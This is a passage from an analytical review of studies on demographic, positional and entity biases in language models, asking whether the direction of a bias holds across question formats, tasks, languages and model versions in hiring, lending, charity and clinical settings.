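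Lukk's explanation is that the sign depends on the format of the question. If so, the format is part of what defines a context, and two audits of the same model can correctly report opposite signs if they use different formats.

### Rating people alone and ranking them together

FairFund-Bench consists of appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, like those on GoFundMe. Lukk wrote 75 appeals by hand and made eight versions of each, using names that suggest each combination of four races and two genders, for a total of 600. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5 for priority, ranked groups of two, four or five appeals, and divided $10,000 among the appeals in a group.

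The table shows the effects relative to white claimants, with 95 per cent intervals. Plus means an advantage.

| Claimants | Rated alone (points) | Ranked together (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | no detectable effect |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

For Asian claimants, both intervals exclude zero, one above it and one below. By the rule for two contexts, the p-value is about 0.01, and it stays just below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for the three groups. The result for Hispanic claimants also meets the rule (p = 0.03), but not after the correction. The advantage for Black claimants disappears but does not reverse. All these effects are small. The penalty for Asian claimants amounts to losing one place in about one of every fifteen rankings.

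Lukk's statistical model gives each language model its own average score but assumes that they all share the same lean, so the intervals would be wider for a model outside the 14. One person wrote all the appeals, from only 15 scenarios. The models always rated appeals one at a time and ranked them in groups, so the study can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of seeing several people at once.

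One result is based on ratings and the other on ranks, so they are not harmonised in Slough and Tyson's terms. This difference matters for claims about the model's attitude to Asian claimants, but less for the claimants themselves, whose outcomes will depend on the ranking if a charity ranks its appeals.

### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal extends beyond charity. They paired each of 12 job, 12 loan and 12 emergency care applications with all 40 names Lukk used. Five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the applications, made yes/no decisions and ranked groups of four. Including the side experiments, this took 40,726 requests.

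The main test, chosen before data collection, was whether the effect for Black applicants in hiring differs between rating and ranking. The difference was +0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. None of the 36 planned comparisons across three domains, four groups and three formats was significant after correction for multiple tests.

There are hints of a small advantage for Black applicants in the ratings. It was +0.047 points in hiring (interval 0.002 to 0.092) and +0.045 in lending (0.016 to 0.074), about half of what Lukk found. In triage it was +0.003 (−0.015 to 0.021). Four of the five models showed a positive advantage in hiring. But when two models repeated the hiring ratings with reasoning switched on, the advantage they gave Black applicants fell from +0.075 to +0.009, so it may not appear in systems that reason before they answer.

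The first estimate for hiring rankings was too imprecise to be useful, so Vohra and Ravikiran collected 12,000 more placements. The combined estimate for Black applicants was +0.008 positions, with an interval from −0.044 to +0.060. Equivalence tests put the hiring effects within 0.084 points of zero for ratings and 0.052 positions for rankings. Both bounds are smaller than the effects Lukk published, 0.090 and 0.067. The ratings in lending and triage also exclude an advantage as large as Lukk's, but the rankings there were too imprecise to exclude a penalty as large as Lukk's.

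The comparison with Lukk is flawed, though, because the 0.067 is for Asian claimants, while the precise hiring estimate is for Black applicants. Lukk's data showed no detectable ranking penalty for Black people either, so the two studies agree on that group. For Asian applicants in hiring, the difference between the formats was −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.29 to +0.24 (positive values mean the group does better in ratings). A reversal of the size Lukk found would be about +0.1, well inside that interval.

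Vohra and Ravikiran also gave their five models Lukk's original appeals. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions lower than white ones (interval −0.173 to +0.044), and Black claimants got ratings 0.193 points higher (−0.133 to +0.544). Both estimates have the same sign as Lukk's, but both intervals include zero, so neither estimate confirms that sign.

The results are therefore compatible. Lukk provides reasonable evidence of a small reversal for Asian claimants in charity appeals. Vohra and Ravikiran show that Black job applicants don't face a ranking penalty of similar size from these five models. Neither study settles whether Asian applicants for jobs or loans face a reversal. Answering that would take an extension like the hiring one, analysed for Asian names.

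The studies also differ in whether models could give equal ranks. Lukk required a strict order, which Vohra and Ravikiran suggest may have caused part of the reversal. Lukk's data give some reason to doubt this. If a forced choice between equals were the cause, the penalty should be larger when the appeals in a group are identical, but the Asian penalty was 0.050 positions for identical appeals and 0.075 for appeals that described different situations. When models divided money among the differing appeals and could split it equally, the median model did so in only 2 per cent of the groups that varied race.

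### A reversal created by the schedule

In one side experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the rating instruction for some of the hiring applications. These are the average ratings:

| Instruction | Black-sounding names | White-sounding names |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 3.15 |
| First rewording | 3.01 | 3.43 |
| Second rewording | 3.05 | 3.48 |

A slight advantage appeared to become a clear penalty under both rewordings because the faulty schedule mentioned earlier gave Black-sounding names the weaker applications. The schedule moved through the list of names in steps that shared a factor with the number of applications, so each application was paired with only some of the names.

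When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications under both instructions, the two rewordings changed the racial gap by −0.01 points (interval −0.07 to +0.06) and −0.02 points (−0.08 to +0.04). They then repeated the experiment with each application carrying names of each race equally often, and the changes were +0.01 and −0.01. Both rewordings had used the same schedule, so their earlier agreement was uninformative.

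### Obvious tests and more realistic ones

When the appeals in a group were identical except for race or gender, the median model in Lukk's study divided the $10,000 equally every time. Grok 4.20 was the main exception: it divided the money equally in only 32 to 38 per cent of the groups that varied race. When each name came with a different appeal, equal splits became rare in the groups that varied race and fell to a median of 28 per cent in those that varied gender. The average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102.

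These dollar figures are averages of absolute gaps, so they don't show a direction. Models give quite different amounts to different appeals, so chance probably accounts for some of the increase.

Lukk suspects that the models recognise the obvious version as a bias test, or have learned to treat such comparisons with care. Lukk's evidence is that models almost never split the money equally when otherwise identical appeals gave different reasons for the need, but those reasons are relevant to a funding decision. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested also gave equal ranks to copies that differed only in a hobby, which suggests that identical content is enough to produce equal treatment, whether or not race is involved.

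Vohra and Ravikiran's main hiring rankings were more realistic, because the four applications differed in quality, and the ties disappeared completely. The models also stopped describing the task as a fairness test. Asked in their own words what a request was for, they called it one in 89 per cent of cases with identical applications and 2 per cent with varied ones. (A multiple-choice version of the question gave 70 per cent for the varied ones, but also 74 per cent for groups that contained no demographic comparison, so it mostly measured the appeal of the option.)

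A hidden preference about Black applicants should have appeared in these rankings, but the estimate was +0.008 positions. No lean appeared either when the models had to submit their hiring decision through a software function, as an automated screening system would. The gap there was +1.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to +4.2. For hiring, the added realism made a measurement possible but didn't uncover a hidden lean. That result covers five models and 12 job applications, and models could still behave differently when given much fuller prompts with company descriptions and long instructions.

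### From one generation of models to the next

A tendency can also change sign when a developer replaces the model. Gao and colleagues put the same 24,024 pairs of job applicants to 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. In the table, plus means an advantage for white-sounding names or for men, in percentage points. (The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

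| Model | Released | Said yes to | Race gap (95% interval) | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) | −0.53 |
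| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 |
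| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 favoured men and white-sounding names. All 13 later models had a negative race gap. Nine of these gaps were significant, and seven remained so after correction for 14 tests. Of the 12 later models with gender results, ten significantly favoured women, and the other two had gaps close to zero.

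Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but GPT-3.5 is the only model representing 2023, so the data can't show whether models in general changed direction or GPT-3.5 was unusual for its time. Older audits don't resolve this question either. In Lukk's list, a 2023 audit found that Claude 2.0 favoured women and minorities, while a 2024 audit of Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5 found the opposite, but the two audits had different designs. The safer conclusion is that none of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names in this test.

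GPT-3.5 also differs from the other models in that it accepted nearly all applicants. It refused about 8 per cent of the white-sounding applicants and 10 per cent of the Black-sounding ones. Its odds ratio is about 1.30 in favour of white-sounding applicants, while Llama-3.1-8B's is 1.13 in favour of Black-sounding applicants, even though Llama's gap is larger in percentage points. The choice of scale therefore changes which model leans more strongly, but not the direction in which either leans.

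The gaps follow no steady trend after 2023. Two Llama models released four months apart have gaps of −3.01 and −0.16. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then, as the methods matured, back towards it. The OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4-mini fit this account, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, doesn't fit it well. The study also never compares the same model before and after such training.

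GPT-oss-120b said yes to 13 per cent of applicants in the race test and 45 per cent in the gender test, although the same procedure produced both sets of applicants. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference. Names alone seem unlikely to cause it, so something else about the setup may have changed between the tests. This is a reason for some caution about individual rows.

An employer that switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini would have seen both leans reverse, even with the same prompts. An estimate of sign therefore applies only to the model version tested, and an auditor has to repeat at least part of the audit when the version changes.

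Among recent models, a lean towards women is more consistent than a lean towards men. Havinga found it in five of six models, and GPT-4o-mini also chose women more often than men when it compared résumés in pairs. But Lukk found no gender effect in ratings of charity appeals, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant one in any domain or format. The size of the lean towards women seems to depend on the task, but none of these studies found a recent model with a clear lean towards men.

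### Signs that held across languages and wordings

In Lukk's study, the most consistent effects came from the reason someone needed money. Models gave people whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, $469 more on average than people who had caused it themselves. People with self-inflicted trouble got $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking, and people with a stigmatised cause got $795 more if they were taking steps to recover. Across 14 models, three tasks and three comparisons, 125 of the 126 results have the expected sign. The exception is the difference between Mistral Large's ratings of outside and self-inflicted causes, which is indistinguishable from zero.

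The gaps vary much more in size than in sign. Grok 4.20 gave people in recovery an extra $3,508, while the other 13 models averaged about $590, compared with $795 for all 14. Telling the models to consider need or merit also made the gaps larger. People may reasonably disagree about whether the cause of a need should matter. If it shouldn't, this tendency is far larger than any the names produced, and it would accumulate over almost any mix of appeals and models in the study.

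*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, which found no reversal between English and Chinese, also varied the model's role. Three models answered survey questions as themselves, as a described person, or as a forecaster of that person's answer. They leaned towards benevolent answers in all three roles, most strongly when answering as themselves and least strongly when forecasting. Even when the study rewrote the described people as selfish and tolerant of harm, the models' answers never fell below the human average on social desirability, helping others or aversion to harm.

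This stability holds within particular models and types of question, but the signs are mixed across them. The paper's text gives 83 positive results out of 108 for 18 models, while its main table gives 103 out of 138 for 23 models. All 23 lean towards socially desirable answers, but on emotional softening, ten are positive and 13 negative. The sign can also vary with model size. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest models were slightly less averse to harm than people are, and the largest were more averse. So a researcher who uses one model in two languages can probably rely on the sign, but one who switches to another model can do so only for social desirability and, with a single exception, aversion to harm.

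*BanglaBBQ* (Gomes, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested stereotypes common in Bangladesh. Each question concerns two people, one of whom belongs to a stereotyped group, such as widows or graduates of religious schools. The context gives too little information to answer, so the right choice is "unknown". A model scores +1 if it always gives the answer that fits the stereotype and −1 if it always gives the opposite answer. It scores zero if it always chooses "unknown" or if its wrong answers are split evenly between the two people.

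| Model | English | Bangla |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.425 | +0.336 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.293 | +0.210 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +0.475 | +0.399 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.146 | +0.218 |

All the scores are positive, but three models score lower in Bangla than in English and the fourth scores higher. Among the 40 combinations of model, language and stereotype category, 39 lean towards the stereotype and one is exactly zero (Qwen3-4B on regional origin in Bangla). Three models also answered under two other wordings of the instructions. The signs stayed the same, although GPT-4.1-mini's score in Bangla ranged from +0.141 to +0.402. Under one of those wordings, GPT-4.1-mini was more biased in Bangla than in English, so the sign of the difference between languages was less stable than the sign of the bias.

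The choice of questions also affected the size of the lean. Gomes and colleagues kept only questions whose stereotype local annotators recognised. In English, GPT-4.1-mini scored +0.475 on the questions they kept and +0.179 on those they rejected. When the context did give the answer, the two commercial models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always chose that answer, whether or not it fitted the stereotype, so an auditor who used only such questions would have found no lean in either model.

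Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, with 1.9 billion data points from 16 open-weight models. They inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies into sentences whose wording already determined the right label. For example, a sentence might say that a country's funding claims had collapsed when partners asked for proof, and the model had to judge whether the country was credible. If a model judged Sweden and Algeria differently in the same sentence, the difference had to come from the name.

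On average, the models favoured left-wing and centrist politicians over right-wing ones and Western countries over the Global South. They favoured the same groups in English, Russian and Chinese and under four styles of prompt, but the effects were more than twice as large in English. Artificial sentences might not resemble real use, so Elbouanani and colleagues compared scores from them with scores from news articles, tweets and other real texts. For two versions of Llama-3-70B, the correlations between these scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.98.

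For each sentence, they subtract the average score over all the names, so a negative score means worse than the average country or politician, and there are always some names with negative scores. The scores therefore can't show whether a model is too harsh or too lenient overall.

A stable sign for a broad group doesn't guarantee one for its parts. The average score for Chinese names was +0.021 in English and −0.054 in Chinese. The difference between the languages is significant, but Elbouanani and colleagues don't test whether each average differs from zero, so this is only a possible reversal.

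### Signs that changed with the task, the language or the quality of the options

The same study found clearer reversals between tasks. Israel scored an average of +0.149 on three tasks, including diplomatic credibility, and −0.427 on detecting breaches of international law. The average over all four tasks is +0.005. An auditor who saw only that figure would wrongly conclude that the models treat Israel like an average country. Financial companies scored +0.103 for the quality of their products and −0.139 for breaking rules, while agricultural companies showed the opposite pattern.

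These reversals could reflect reputations that a model picked up from its training text. For example, a bank may be known both for good service and for fines. If so, the sign depends on which reputation the question evokes, much as the nationality effects in PowerBench depended on who stood to lose power. An auditor could then predict some reversals by asking what a name is known for in each domain.

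*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) reports a reversal between languages. Zhang and Beheshti gave 15 models clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese, and asked whether each note contained an error. Most notes came in two versions that differed in one sentence, one with an error and one without. The tendency here is to report too many errors or too few.

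The same model could default to "no error" in one language and report too many errors in another. These defaults strongly affected the results. Random guessing would get both notes in a pair right about 25 per cent of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did worse because they tended to give both notes the same answer.

Suppose that half of the notes in each language contain an error, and a model flags 90 per cent of notes in English and 10 per cent in Japanese. If the two languages are used equally, the excess flags in English offset the shortfall in Japanese, and the overall rate is 50 per cent, which matches the true share of notes with errors. But doctors who work in English would get many false alarms, and those who work in Japanese would miss most of the errors.

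However, Zhang and Beheshti used a separate test set for each language, so the notes may differ in more than language. The benevolence study reduced this problem by using translations of the same questions. To establish that language itself reverses the default, Zhang and Beheshti would have to test translations of the same notes.

A model's preference for the first or second option shown can reverse within a single task. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three small models to choose the better of two résumés, or the better of two paint colours for a child's room. They sorted the options into four levels of quality and showed every pair in both orders. The models favoured the first option when the options were good and the second when they were poor. The quality at which the preference reversed was highest for Claude 3 Haiku and lowest for Llama 3 8B.

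This is a true reversal in the sense used here, because the question and the measure stay the same and only the quality of the options changes. The effect is also large. With two colours of fairly good quality, GPT-4o-mini chose the first one every time at its most predictable setting, and 89 per cent of the time when its answers could vary. The gender lean was small by comparison. When a man and a woman competed, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its preferred position in 92.8 per cent of cases, against 93.6 per cent when both had the same gender.

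An order effect might be harmless if the model used position only to break ties. Yin and colleagues checked this by asking each question many times at the more variable setting. In eight of 12 combinations of model and colour quality, the model chose one colour significantly more often across both orders, so it had a preference, which the order could override. In one case, a model chose the worse of two résumés because of its position, although it preferred the other by a factor of 1.5 overall.

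All three models are old, and the colour comparisons used very few colours at each level of quality. But position still matters in newer models. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate listed first gained an average of 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18). That average covers applications of four quality levels, so it could hide a reversal like the one Yin and colleagues found. If it does, an employer who lists candidates alphabetically would favour names early in the alphabet when the field is strong and later names when it is weak.

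### Losing a favourite answer is not a reversal

Some studies measure stability but not direction, and their results can easily be mistaken for evidence of reversals. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as picking a random butterfly or number. They asked each question 30 times directly and then in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation.

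On average, the models gave the same answer more than 65 per cent of the time on 52.8 per cent of the questions. Only about a quarter of these strong preferences persisted when the situation changed. Olmo-3-7B-SFT chose the monarch butterfly in all of its direct answers and 93 per cent of the reframed ones. It chose 42 as its random number 73 per cent of the time when asked directly, but only 13 per cent of the time after reframing, when its most common answer was 3.

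A sign needs a reference point and two directions, and a choice among many butterflies or numbers has neither, so it would be wrong to conclude that three-quarters of models' leans reverse. An auditor could get a signed effect by comparing how often the model picks 42 with how often it would by chance. If a hundred numbers were equally likely, chance would give 1 per cent. The model's rate is 72 percentage points above that when it is asked directly and 12 points above it after reframing, so the lean towards 42 shrinks by a factor of six but keeps the same sign.

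Vo and colleagues' definition of survival also combines two quantities. They multiply the favourite answer's share in direct questions by its share in reframed ones, and count it as surviving if the product is above 0.40. A favourite with shares of 70 and 55 per cent has a product of 0.385 and fails, even though the model still gives that answer to more than half of the reframed questions.

The same change would mean more if the model had only two options, such as hiring or rejecting an applicant. If it says yes to 73 per cent of applicants when asked one way and 13 per cent when asked another, its usual answer has changed from yes to no, which is a reversal relative to an even split. These rates don't show whether men or women gain from the change. The auditor can find that out only by swapping the applicants' gender under both versions of the question.
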